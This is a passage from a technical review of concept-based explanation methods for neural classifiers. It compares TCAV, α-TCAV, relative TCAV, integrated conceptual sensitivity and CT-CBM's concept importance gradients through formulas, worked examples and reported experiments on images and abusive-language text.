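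Kim and colleagues then asked whether people could learn the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for one prediction. They recruited 50 people online and showed each of them maps for one network, four images at a time. One of the two kinds of map came from integrated gradients, the attribution method that CIG builds on. Participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that they would have understood TCAV better.

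The third test used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this score pointed to a plausible cause. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

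Unlike a bottleneck, TCAV offers no way of doing so. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) describes a bottleneck for the same disease, in which a network predicts six diagnostic signs and a logistic regression grades the disease from them. Its designers also trained a version with only the four most common signs, because they had too little training data. TCAV needs less, since the examples of a concept can come from outside the training data. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search to show that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell".

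### TCAV for text

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) adapted TCAV to text in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, and CT-CBM follows their version. They wanted to know why classifiers trained on abusive language from before the COVID-19 pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They hypothesised that the classifiers recognised explicit abuse, with insults and profanity, but not implicit abuse, such as a tweet describing the virus as a Chinese attack.

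They collected 100 tweets for each concept and made 1,000 CAVs for each, averaging the embeddings of five randomly chosen tweets every time. They had also tried Kim's method of training a linear classifier against random texts, but the results depended so much on the random texts that they could not be reproduced. They used 2,000 random tweets as inputs instead of tweets from the abusive class, after finding that the choice made little difference.

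The table gives the average TCAV scores for the abusive class. The last two columns give each classifier's F1 score on two sets of tweets from the pandemic, one where the abuse is mostly explicit and one where it is mostly implicit. F1 combines the share of abusive tweets the classifier catches with the share of flagged tweets that are abusive.

| Training data | Random tweets | COVID-19 | Explicit abuse | Implicit abuse | F1, mostly explicit | F1, mostly implicit |
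|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, before the pandemic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Tweets, before the pandemic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Tweets from the pandemic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The scores match the classifiers' successes and failures. Nejadgholi and colleagues also used them to choose training data. They added a new tweet to the examples of explicit abuse and recomputed the score, which should fall if the tweet is not explicit. Retraining the Wikipedia classifier with the 3,000 pandemic tweets that lowered the score most raised its F1 on implicit abuse from 0.27 to 0.61. Choosing the tweets on which the classifier was least confident raised F1 to at most 0.54, with 4,000 tweets. Choosing training data is a different task from choosing bottleneck concepts, but this result shows that the score can carry useful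 information about a text classifier.

The random concept scores 0.00 here, not 0.5. The likely reason is that a plain average of concept texts is not a difference between two sets. It equals the average embedding of tweets in general, $m$, plus whatever shift $d$ is specific to the concept, so the sensitivity is

$$\nabla g \cdot (m + d) = \nabla g \cdot m + \nabla g \cdot d$$

The first term is the same for every concept. If it is −0.4, random tweets get a TCAV score of 0 because their $d$ is close to zero, and so does a concept that raises the logit by 0.1. Only concepts that raise the logit by more than 0.4 get a positive sensitivity. The random concept would be highly significant in a test against 0.5, so Nejadgholi and colleagues had to compare each concept with the random one.

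The spread of the CAVs' scores also affects how to read their average. In the Wikipedia classifier, a second set of implicitly abusive tweets has an average score of 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.44. That is close to 0.47, the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, which occurs when every score is either 0 or 1. So about a third of the CAVs raise the logit for nearly all inputs and the rest for almost none, rather than each CAV raising it for about a third of the inputs. This is close to what happens at a linear last layer.

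Bhan and colleagues state that CT-CBM applies TCAV as in this study, but they define their CAVs as mean differences. The subtraction removes the shared term $m$, which returns the neutral point of the CT-CBM score to 0.5. Scores computed with such CAVs are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

### From a score near 1 to an important concept

Suppose "financial terms" has a score near 1 for business. To conclude that the concept is important to the class, one has to assume that

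1. the CAV stands for financial terms,
2. the response to a tiny step predicts the response to the full change that financial terms make,
3. a higher business logit makes the business label more likely,
4. a response that most inputs share is also a large one, and
5. the classifier meets the concept in the articles it classifies and uses it there.

Different methods for computing a CAV can give sensitivities of opposite sign, so the assumption about the CAV needs checking.

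The assumption about step size can fail whenever the head is not linear. Suppose moving an article a distance $s$ along the CAV changes its business logit by $0.1s - 0.3s^2$. The slope at $s = 0$ is 0.1, so TCAV counts the article as one that the concept pushes towards the business class. But in the earlier news example, articles with financial terms lay one unit further along the CAV than other articles, and moving this article that far lowers its logit by 0.2.

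TCAV measures the effect on one logit at a time, but a higher logit makes a class more likely only if the other logits don't rise as much. In one of the networks that de la Brosse and colleagues trained, "building" scored 0.87 for the presence of caddisflies and 0.98 for their absence. Either a step towards buildings raises both logits, or it pushes the sites in each class further towards their own class. We can't tell from the scores which prediction buildings favour in either case. With the unreliable network excluded, both scores were on the same side of 0.5 for 12 of the 75 combinations of concept, network and insect. Taking the derivative of the difference between two logits, instead of a single logit, could avoid part of this problem.

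The assumption about size is the weakest. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every input scores 1, so it ranks above a concept with a sensitivity of 2 for nine inputs out of ten and −0.01 for the tenth, which scores 0.9. The same problem appeared in another of the insect networks, where "surface water" had the highest score of all 15 concepts for the presence of caddisflies, at 0.97, while "wetland" had 0.65. De la Brosse and colleagues then recomputed the scores, counting only sensitivities above 0.05. The score for wetland stayed at 0.65, but the score for surface water fell to 0.00 because its sensitivities, though positive at almost every site, were never above 0.05.

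Such a threshold did not work well here. It raised the number of combinations with both scores on the same side of 0.5 from 12 to 27, and de la Brosse and colleagues went back to counting every positive sensitivity. They argue that many weak influences together can determine where insects live. Because they also rescale every gradient to length one, their threshold applies to the angle between the gradient and the CAV, so an input whose logit hardly responds to anything can still pass it.

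A derivative doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. It describes how the class logit would change if the embedding moved in the concept's direction, whether or not any input in the class contains the concept. For example, a business logit might rise along a direction for "poetry" even if no article in the corpus contains poetry. Only experiments that change the concept in the input or the embedding and observe the prediction can directly test whether the classifier uses it.

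Inferring that a concept is unimportant from a score near 0.5 is safer, though not completely safe. If the score stays near 0.5 with several good CAVs, small steps along the concept's direction have no consistent effect on the class's logit. The concept could still matter greatly for individual articles if it raises the logit for about half of them and lowers it for the rest.

### Counting in degrees: α-TCAV

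Reducing each sensitivity to its sign also makes the score unstable. If an input's true sensitivity is zero, its estimated sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random examples the analyst adds. In most of the settings that Wenkmann and Garreau tried, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as they added random examples, and an analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They therefore advise averaging the scores from several smaller batches.

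Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute that advice. They use all the examples for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \text{average over } x \in X_k \text{ of } \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so an input with a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every input contributes one half, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score becomes ordinary TCAV.

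To choose $\alpha$, they model the estimated sensitivity of one input as the true value $\mu$ plus normally distributed error with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. They propose two values:

$$\alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}$$

With $\alpha^\dagger$, an input contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. With $\alpha^*$, the expected contribution is the same as when averaging over $s$ batches, but its variance is about a third lower.

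Their formulas give the following values for five batches. In the clear case, the input's true sensitivity is positive and twice the standard error of an estimate from all $N$ examples.

| Method | Variance, neutral input | Expected contribution, clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Average over five batches | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.083 | 0.92 |
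| α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ | 0.032 | 0.81 |

Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaging over batches makes the score more stable, but part of that stability comes from pulling the score towards 0.5. Each batch yields a noisier CAV, so more of the individual scores have the wrong sign. Schnoor and colleagues are right that variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a method, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance but would be useless.

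None of the variances for the neutral input depend on $N$, however, so the remedy reduces the randomness in that input's contribution without eliminating it. Both recommended values of $\alpha$ grow with the number of examples, and the curve becomes steeper at the same rate as the estimates become more precise. With $\alpha^\dagger$, a neutral input's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are.

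For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each input's sensitivity by its own standard error $\tau(x)$ before applying $\Phi$. For a mean-difference CAV, the standard error follows from the covariance formula in the previous section:

$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{var}_+}{n_+} + \frac{\operatorname{var}_-}{n_-}$$

Here $\operatorname{var}_+$ and $\operatorname{var}_-$ are the variances of the concept and comparison embeddings after projection onto the input's gradient.

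α-TCAV solves only part of the sign problem. In the example of the five business articles, suppose every sensitivity has a standard error of 0.05. The four small positive values are then well within the error, and with $\alpha^\dagger$ they contribute 0.58, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.73. The large negative value contributes 0, so the score is 0.51 instead of 0.8. With a hundred times as many examples, the standard error drops to 0.005, the four articles contribute almost 1 each, and the score rises to 0.79. Ranking concepts by importance requires discounting sensitivities that are small compared with the others, but α-TCAV only discounts those that are small compared with their own uncertainty.

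Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on the CUB bird photographs with ten attributes, ten species and three training runs. They recomputed every CAV 250 times from 40, 160 or 400 examples. α-TCAV with $\alpha^*$ varied least and closely followed the average over batches, while ordinary TCAV varied most. The variance of ordinary TCAV fell as the number of examples grew, but more slowly than the variance of the CAV, presumably because only some of the inputs in a class are close to neutral.

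α-TCAV hardly changed the order of the concepts, and its rank correlation with the method it replaces was close to 1 for both values of $\alpha$. The choice of comparison examples had a much larger effect. Comparing birds with and without an attribute inside each species, instead of pooling all species, considerably changed the share of positive sensitivities for many pairs of attribute and species. For selecting bottleneck concepts, α-TCAV is therefore mainly useful for marking which scores are uncertain, and choosing comparison examples carefully improves the ranking more. In CT-CBM, where each CAV uses the whole training set, the standard errors should be small for all but the rarest concepts, so α-TCAV and the earlier method should give nearly equal scores.

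### Turning scores into a ranking

Ranking concepts by TCAV score often fails because of ties. For a standard image network in the insect study, five of the 15 concepts scored 0.90 for the presence of stoneflies and eight scored 0.10, so only two had a score that no other concept shared.

This pattern arises when the gradients of all inputs lie along nearly the same line, pointing one way for 90% of the inputs and the opposite way for the rest. Any CAV then has positive sensitivity for only one of the two groups, so its score is either 0.90 or 0.10. With a linear last layer, all inputs have the same gradient, so every score is 0 or 1.

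De la Brosse and colleagues break the ties with relative TCAV, which builds on the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues. To compare concepts $i$ and $j$, they subtract one average embedding from the other:

$$v_{ij} = \bar h_i - \bar h_j$$

The relative TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which a step along $v_{ij}$ raises the class's logit. A score above 0.5 means that moving from concept $j$ towards concept $i$ raises the logit for most of these inputs, and it counts as a win for $i$. Each concept's rank depends on how many of the other 14 it beats. The procedure needs 105 comparisons for 15 concepts and 4,950 for 100, but no random examples.

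Counting wins recovers some of the information about size that the plain score discards. Suppose the gradient is the same for all inputs, and its dot products with the average embeddings of woodland, wetland and hedgerow are 5, 4 and 2, compared with 0 for random images. All three concepts score 1 against random images. When the concepts are compared with each other, woodland wins twice, wetland once and hedgerow never, because the sign of $\nabla g \cdot (\bar h_i - \bar h_j)$ depends on which concept has the larger dot product. In this case, counting wins ranks the concepts by their effects on the logit.

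The results fit this account. For stoneflies, the five concepts tied at 0.90 ranked first, led by woodland and wetland, and the eight tied at 0.10 ranked last. Organic and conventional crops, both at 0.10, came ninth and thirteenth. For caddisflies, surface water fell from first by plain score to eighth by wins, as expected for a concept whose sensitivities were all tiny.

When gradients differ between inputs, wins can form a cycle. Suppose a class has three inputs, whose responses rank three concepts as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Then A beats B on two inputs, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every concept has one win and the ranking is a tie again. A narrow win also counts as much as an overwhelming one.

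Wins are also relative in that some concept comes first even if every candidate lowers the class's logit. The concepts at the bottom may be as informative as those at the top. Cereal crops came last for the presence of stoneflies and first for their absence, and a bottleneck can use such a concept by giving it a negative weight. Keeping only the top concepts for one class would miss it, so the ranking has to cover every class.

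## Concept importance gradients, an attribution projected on a concept

TCAV relies on the slope of a class output at one point, which can be a poor measure of how much a concept has contributed to that output. Suppose the probability of the class "business" depends only on an article's position along the direction for "financial terms". This probability rises linearly from 0 to 1 between positions 0 and 1, then stays at 1. An article at position 0.1 has a slope of 1, although its financial terms have raised the probability by only 0.1. An article at position 2 has a slope of 0, so it doesn't count towards the TCAV score, although its financial terms account for the whole probability.

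Researchers call this flattening saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used the same curve to argue against explaining predictions by gradients alone, and proposed integrated gradients (IG) instead. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) extends the objection to conceptual sensitivity, since a large derivative may accompany a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Both papers work with probabilities, which always flatten near 0 and 1, while the logits of a linear head never flatten.

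### Integrated gradients

IG explains the difference between the output for an input and the output for a baseline, which stands for the absence of information. For images the baseline is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each coordinate's average by the distance that coordinate has moved. Applied to an embedding $h(x)$ with a baseline embedding $h'$, it gives coordinate $i$ the attribution

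$$\text{IG}_i(x) = \Delta_i\,\bar G_i, \qquad \Delta = h(x) - h', \qquad \bar G = \int_0^1 \nabla g_k(h' + t\Delta)\,dt$$

Here $\Delta$ is the displacement from the baseline and $\bar G$ is the average gradient along the path. The article at position 2 is 2 away from the baseline at position 0. The slope is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For the article at position 0.1, the slope is 1 along the whole path, so the attribution is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Both attributions equal the rise in probability from the baseline.

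With more than one coordinate, the attributions add up to the change in output. At each point on the line, the output changes at the rate $\nabla g_k \cdot \Delta$, and integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \Delta \cdot \bar G = g_k(h(x)) - g_k(h')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, a term unrelated to whether a list of concepts is complete. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line.

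The straight line is only one possible path, and others can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that equals the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). On the straight line the first number is always the smaller one, so IG gives it the whole change of 1. A method that changes one number at a time and averages over both orders gives each number one half. They concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective, but defend the straight line by proving that, among methods that follow a single path, only IG always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such proofs don't free IG of assumptions, because each one depends on a prior choice of which kinds of method and path to consider.

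### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

IG attributes an output to individual numbers, while a builder needs an attribution to concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest treating the concepts themselves as the features, and several methods do so. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) derives seven importance scores for concepts from existing attribution methods. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) combines CAVs with a generalised form of IG and reports better agreement than TCAV with a case where the right answer is known. The score most easily confused with CIG is Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), from Schrouff's group. For a CAV $v$ of length one, it is

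$$\text{ICS}(x) = (\Delta \cdot v)\,(\bar G \cdot v)$$

The first factor measures how far the input lies from the baseline along the concept's direction. The second is the average slope in that direction. Their product is the attribution IG would assign to the concept if the embedding had a coordinate axis along $v$. A class's score for the concept is the average of this product over the class's inputs.

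Reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. ICS therefore gives "financial terms" and "no financial terms" the same score, whereas a TCAV score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. A positive ICS for business can mean that financial terms favour business and the article has many of them, or that match results count against business and the article has few of them.

The scores of several concepts do not necessarily add up to the change in output. Concept directions overlap, so two concepts with nearly the same CAV both get credit for the same change.

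Schrouff and colleagues tried several baselines that are supposed to carry no information, such as a white image, random noise and a point at which the network is undecided. They also designed a "concept-forgetting" baseline, which moves the input's own embedding back along the CAV by a distance $\lambda$. The whole displacement then lies in the concept's direction, so ICS reduces to a difference between two outputs:

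$$\text{ICS}(x) = g_k(h(x)) - g_k(h(x) - \lambda v)$$

This version needs no integral, but it needs a value for $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, every concept gets a small score, and if it is very large, every direction looks relevant. Schrouff and colleagues left the tuning to later work. They also warned that moving an embedding is not the same as removing the concept from an image, because there may be no image with the resulting embedding. They could even produce images that looked unchanged and kept their predicted class, although the CAV's classifier changed its prediction of whether they contained the concept.

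A second closed form applies to the last layer of a classifier with two classes, which computes the probability $\sigma(z)$ with $z = w \cdot h(x) + b$. The baseline is the nearest point at which the probability is 0.5. The displacement is then $zw/\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the average gradient is $w(\sigma(z) - 0.5)/z$. Projecting both onto $v$ and multiplying gives

$$\text{ICS}(x) = \left(\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2 \big(\sigma(z) - 0.5\big)$$

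The score squares the cosine similarity between the CAV and the class weights. If the probability is 0.9, a concept with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.004. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a poorly estimated CAV can therefore greatly reduce the score.

### The coloured bars

To test TCAV and ICS against a known answer, Schrouff's group used noisy images of a single bar, with its colour (red or green) and orientation (horizontal or vertical) varied independently. They trained a small three-layer network to recognise the orientation, and it classified every test image correctly. Changing a bar's colour changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average, so the output barely depended on colour.

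A linear classifier could still separate red bars from green ones perfectly in all three of the network's layers, since nothing in the training required the network to discard the difference. TCAV gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV ignores their size. ICS for colour was close to 0 in the examples that Schrouff and colleagues show, while for orientation it was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

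They repeated the comparison with a second network that recognised colour and ignored orientation. To measure how well a score separates the two cases, they subtracted a concept's score in the network that ignores it from its score in the network that uses it. For TCAV the ideal difference is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. The median difference was 0 for three of the six combinations of concept and layer, and between 0.93 and 1 for the others. An irrelevant concept's score jumped between 0 and 1 as they resampled the examples used to compute the CAV. The ICS differences were always positive, with medians between 0.33 and 0.56 for a black baseline.

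These results count against TCAV, but they don't show that integration causes the improvement. ICS differs from TCAV both in averaging the gradient along a path and in keeping the size of the result instead of counting signs. A plain average of the sensitivities, with no baseline or integral, might also have given colour a low score, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

### Pasted objects and photographs

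The next test used more realistic images, made by pasting one of ten kinds of object onto one of ten kinds of scene. One network was trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The table gives the median difference between a concept's score in the network whose task depends on it and its score in the other network, at the last layer of a standard image network. The ranges in the TCAV column contain 95% of the resampled values.

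| Concept | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting baseline | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

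ICS separates relevant from irrelevant concepts with all three baselines, but the choice of baseline changes the size of the difference by a factor of 12 or more. It also changes the order of the differences, since the three scenes have larger differences than the three objects with the concept-forgetting baseline but smaller or equal differences with the undecided point.

ICS did worse in earlier layers, where some differences were close to zero. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that CAVs are less reliable when a layer has many more dimensions than there are examples. When they cut the number of examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 in the coloured-bars test, the difference fell from 45% to 15%. This should be less of a problem for text classifiers, whose embeddings are much smaller.

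Both tests are easy in that each concept is either a class the network has to identify or irrelevant to its task. Someone ranking candidate concepts for a bottleneck mostly has to compare concepts of middling importance, for which Schrouff and colleagues had no ground truth.

ICS can separate concepts that TCAV leaves tied. For photographs of basketball games, TCAV gave the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jerseys the same score of 1, while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. The players' perceived gender and skin colour had TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91, but their ICS was indistinguishable from that of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The ranking is plausible, since many of the training pictures show only a ball. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

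They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time. Those who saw the class-wide ICS scores got 65%, and those who also saw the scores for each picture got 82%. Part of that gain may have come from participants reading the answer off the scores, since ICS tends to grow with the predicted probability. The class-wide scores, the kind a builder would use for ranking, didn't help with this task.

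### How CT-CBM defines CIG

Bhan and colleagues present CIG as a new approach and don't cite ICS. (Concept Gradient, despite its similar name, is a different method.) For each training text, they compute the IG vector of the embedding, using the output for the text's true class. The baseline is the embedding of a text made only of padding, the filler that language models use to bring short texts up to a fixed length. They take the dot product of the IG vector with the concept's CAV, drop the sign and average over the $n$ training texts:

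$$\text{CIG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big|\sum_i v_i\,\Delta_i(x)\,\bar G_i(x)\Big|$$

Bhan and colleagues don't rescale their mean-difference CAVs to length one, so a longer CAV raises the score. Their printed formula passes a single coordinate to the head, but the head takes the whole embedding as input. The formula above therefore uses the standard form of IG.

In the news example with two-number embeddings, the article about a chipmaker's results has the embedding (2, 1), and the business weights are (1.5, −0.5). If the padding text's embedding is (0, 0), the IG vector is (3, −0.5), and its entries add up to the article's business logit of 2.5. The CAV for financial terms is (1, 0), so the article contributes 3 to that concept's score.

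As with TCAV, each additional concept requires only one more dot product per text. Bhan and colleagues report that CIG took about 0.7 seconds on each of five data sets, while TCAV took between 1.9 and 4.8 seconds. Both are fast enough that speed is hardly a reason to prefer either score.

CIG uses the true class even when the classifier predicts another one. If the classifier labels a technology article as business, CIG explains the technology output rather than the business output that determined the label. This should matter little for an accurate classifier.

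### Three factors instead of two projections

For a single text, ICS and CIG combine the same ingredients differently:

$$\text{ICS} = \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i v_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \bar G_i v_i\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{CIG} = \Big|\sum_i v_i\,\Delta_i\,\bar G_i\Big|$$

ICS projects the displacement and the average gradient onto the concept separately, then multiplies the two results. CIG multiplies three numbers for each coordinate, then adds up the products. The differences described next are inferred from the formulas, and neither group tested them experimentally.

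If a CAV lies along a single axis, CIG equals the magnitude of ICS times the length of the CAV. In the chipmaker example, both scores are 3. CIG is therefore a sensible measure for a concept that has its own coordinate in the embedding, but researchers use CAVs because most concepts may not have one.

When a concept involves several coordinates, either score can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a text's embedding differs from the baseline only by the concept, so that the CAV and the displacement are both (2, 1). If the average gradient is (1, −4), the concept changes the output by 2 × 1 + 1 × (−4) = −2, and ICS with a unit CAV is also −2. The IG vector is (2, −4), and its dot product with the CAV is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 0, so CIG is 0 even though the concept changes the output. If the average gradient is (1, −2) instead, the concept leaves the output unchanged and ICS is 0, but CIG is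 2.

A CAV with equal entries is another odd case. For the CAV (1, 1), CIG sums the attributions, so by the completeness property it equals the size of the total change in output from the baseline. A concept that happened to have this CAV would get credit for everything that distinguishes the text from padding.

### Dependence on the coordinate axes

CIG also depends on the orientation of the embedding's axes. The next table shows a CAV of (1, 1), a displacement of (2, 0) and an average gradient of (0, 1), first in the original axes and then in axes rotated by 45 degrees.

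| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Displacement | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Average gradient | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| IG vector | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| CIG | 0 | 1.41 |
| ICS with a unit CAV | 1 | 1 |

The rotation doesn't change the text, the concept or the classifier, since a head with rotated weights computes the same outputs from the rotated embedding. ICS stays at 1 because it consists of dot products between pairs of vectors, which depend only on lengths and angles, and rotation preserves both. The sensitivity that TCAV counts is also a dot product, so it stays the same too. CIG multiplies three vectors coordinate by coordinate, and rotation can change that product.

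Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should receive identical attributions. Otherwise an explanation could depend on which of several equivalent solutions training reached. IG meets this requirement for a network's inputs. CIG applies IG to an internal layer, where equivalent networks can represent the same information along different axes. CIG can therefore rank the same concepts differently for two classifiers that behave identically.

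A change of units causes a similar problem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that IG stays the same when one coordinate is rescaled and the model is adjusted to match, such as when switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. But if a coordinate of the embedding grows tenfold, so do its entry in a mean-difference CAV and its contribution to the dot product. TCAV's sensitivity doesn't change as long as the CAV isn't normalized, because the gradient's entry shrinks by the same factor as the CAV's entry grows.

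In defence of CIG, the axes of a real network aren't entirely arbitrary. Activation functions, for example, act on each coordinate separately, which can give individual coordinates a meaning of their own. One could test how much the problem matters for a trained text classifier by rotating the embedding and the head together at random several times and comparing the resulting concept rankings, which takes little compute.

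### What the absolute value discards

CIG takes the absolute value of a concept's contribution in each text before averaging. Suppose a concept contributes +1 to the true class's output in half of the texts and −1 in the other half. The signed average is 0, while CIG is 1. This helps when choosing a bottleneck's concepts, because concepts that count against a class aren't ranked lower for doing so.

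The disadvantage is that random variation no longer cancels out. If a concept's signed values follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its CIG is about 0.8. A concept that contributes 0.5 in every text scores lower. CIG also has no neutral value like 0.5 for TCAV or zero for ICS, so a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what random directions would score. A builder could find out by shuffling the concept labels, recomputing the CAVs and scoring them, much as Schrouff's group did for ICS. CT-CBM's selection procedure uses the scores without such a comparison.

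The average also covers all training texts, including those that don't contain the concept. An article without financial terms still adds to the score for "financial terms" if its IG vector aligns with the CAV. Because the average combines texts from all classes, a concept that matters only for a rare class can rank low. If it contributes 5 in the 2% of texts that belong to that class and nothing elsewhere, it scores 0.1, half as much as a concept that contributes 0.2 in every text.

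### A text of padding as the baseline

The baseline influences CIG through the displacement. Suppose an article has the embedding (2, 3), the average gradient is (1.5, −0.5), and concepts A and B have the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the baseline is padding text at (−8, 1), the displacement is (10, 2) and the IG vector is (15, −1), so the article contributes 15 to A and 2 to B. If the baseline is instead an average article at (2, 1), the displacement is (0, 2) and the IG vector is (0, −1), so the contribution to A falls to 0 while the contribution to B remains 2.

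A scores high with the first baseline because real articles generally differ from padding along the first coordinate. Nearly all texts share this difference, and it may have nothing to do with their topics, so CIG with a padding baseline may favour concepts whose CAVs happen to point along the line from padding to ordinary text.

Padding may not be neutral for a classifier either. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline and advise checking that the output for it is close to zero. Schrouff's group tested supposedly uninformative baselines on their bar-orientation network. The network predicted a vertical bar with a probability of 62% for a black image, 100% for a white one, and 1% for the average activations in the first two layers. With the white baseline, an image of a vertical bar produces no change in output, so its attributions must add up to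 zero even though the network has recognised the bar correctly.

A text classifier also produces some output for a text made up only of padding. If it confidently labels that text as technology, the attributions for technology articles will have a small total and those for business articles a large one. Bhan and colleagues don't report what their classifiers predict for padding, but anyone who uses CIG can check this by running the classifier on one such text.

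### Which layer the attribution starts from

The appendix of the CT-CBM paper describes IG twice. The part on concept importance applies it to the embedding that the classifier's head receives. According to a later part on attribution methods in general, Bhan and colleagues compute IG at the language model's embedding layer, where each word or word fragment enters the model as a list of numbers. Attributions computed there are for individual words, and their coordinates don't correspond to the CAV's.

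The later description probably concerns another use of IG in the same paper, finding the words that activate each concept in the finished bottleneck. The difference could still cause mistakes when someone reimplements CIG. In BERT, one of the language models that Bhan and colleagues used, the word vectors and the final embedding have the same length. Adding up the attributions of all the words would therefore give a vector the same length as the CAV, and the program would return a score without an error. Readers can check the code that Bhan and colleagues released to confirm which layer their experiments used.

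## What both scores reduce to at the classifier's last layer

CT-CBM computes TCAV and CIG at the final embedding, just before the classifier's head. If the head is a single linear layer, its gradient is the same for every text, and both scores reduce to simple formulas in the head's weights. TCAV then no longer reflects the size of a concept's effect. CIG still does, but it also depends on the length of the CAV.

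### TCAV becomes a yes or a no

A head of this kind is affine, which means that it computes each logit as $g_k(h) = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam and colleagues prove what happens to TCAV in this case. The gradient of the logit is $w_k$, whatever the embedding, so the conceptual sensitivity of an input $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v = w_k \cdot v$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, so all inputs have the same sensitivity. TCAV is the share of inputs whose sensitivity is positive, which leaves two possible values:

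$$\text{TCAV} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof also covers several layers that are together affine, such as the average pooling and linear layer at the end of many image networks. Neither score depends on the inputs in these cases, so an analyst can evaluate 100 concepts for four classes with 400 dot products and no texts.

Averaging over repeated runs can hide this. Aslam's group computed the score of "necktie" for the class "non-blonde hair" 30 times, each time with a different SVM direction. In the layer just before the average pooling of an Inception network, the mean was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507. Sixteen runs with a score of 1 and fourteen with a score of 0 give these figures. So the direction of the concept's effect varied between SVMs, but for each SVM it was the same for every image. CT-CBM uses only one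 CAV per concept, so it doesn't produce in-between values. An audit of melanoma classifiers, described in the next section, also found scores of 0 or 1.

### Adding up the classes

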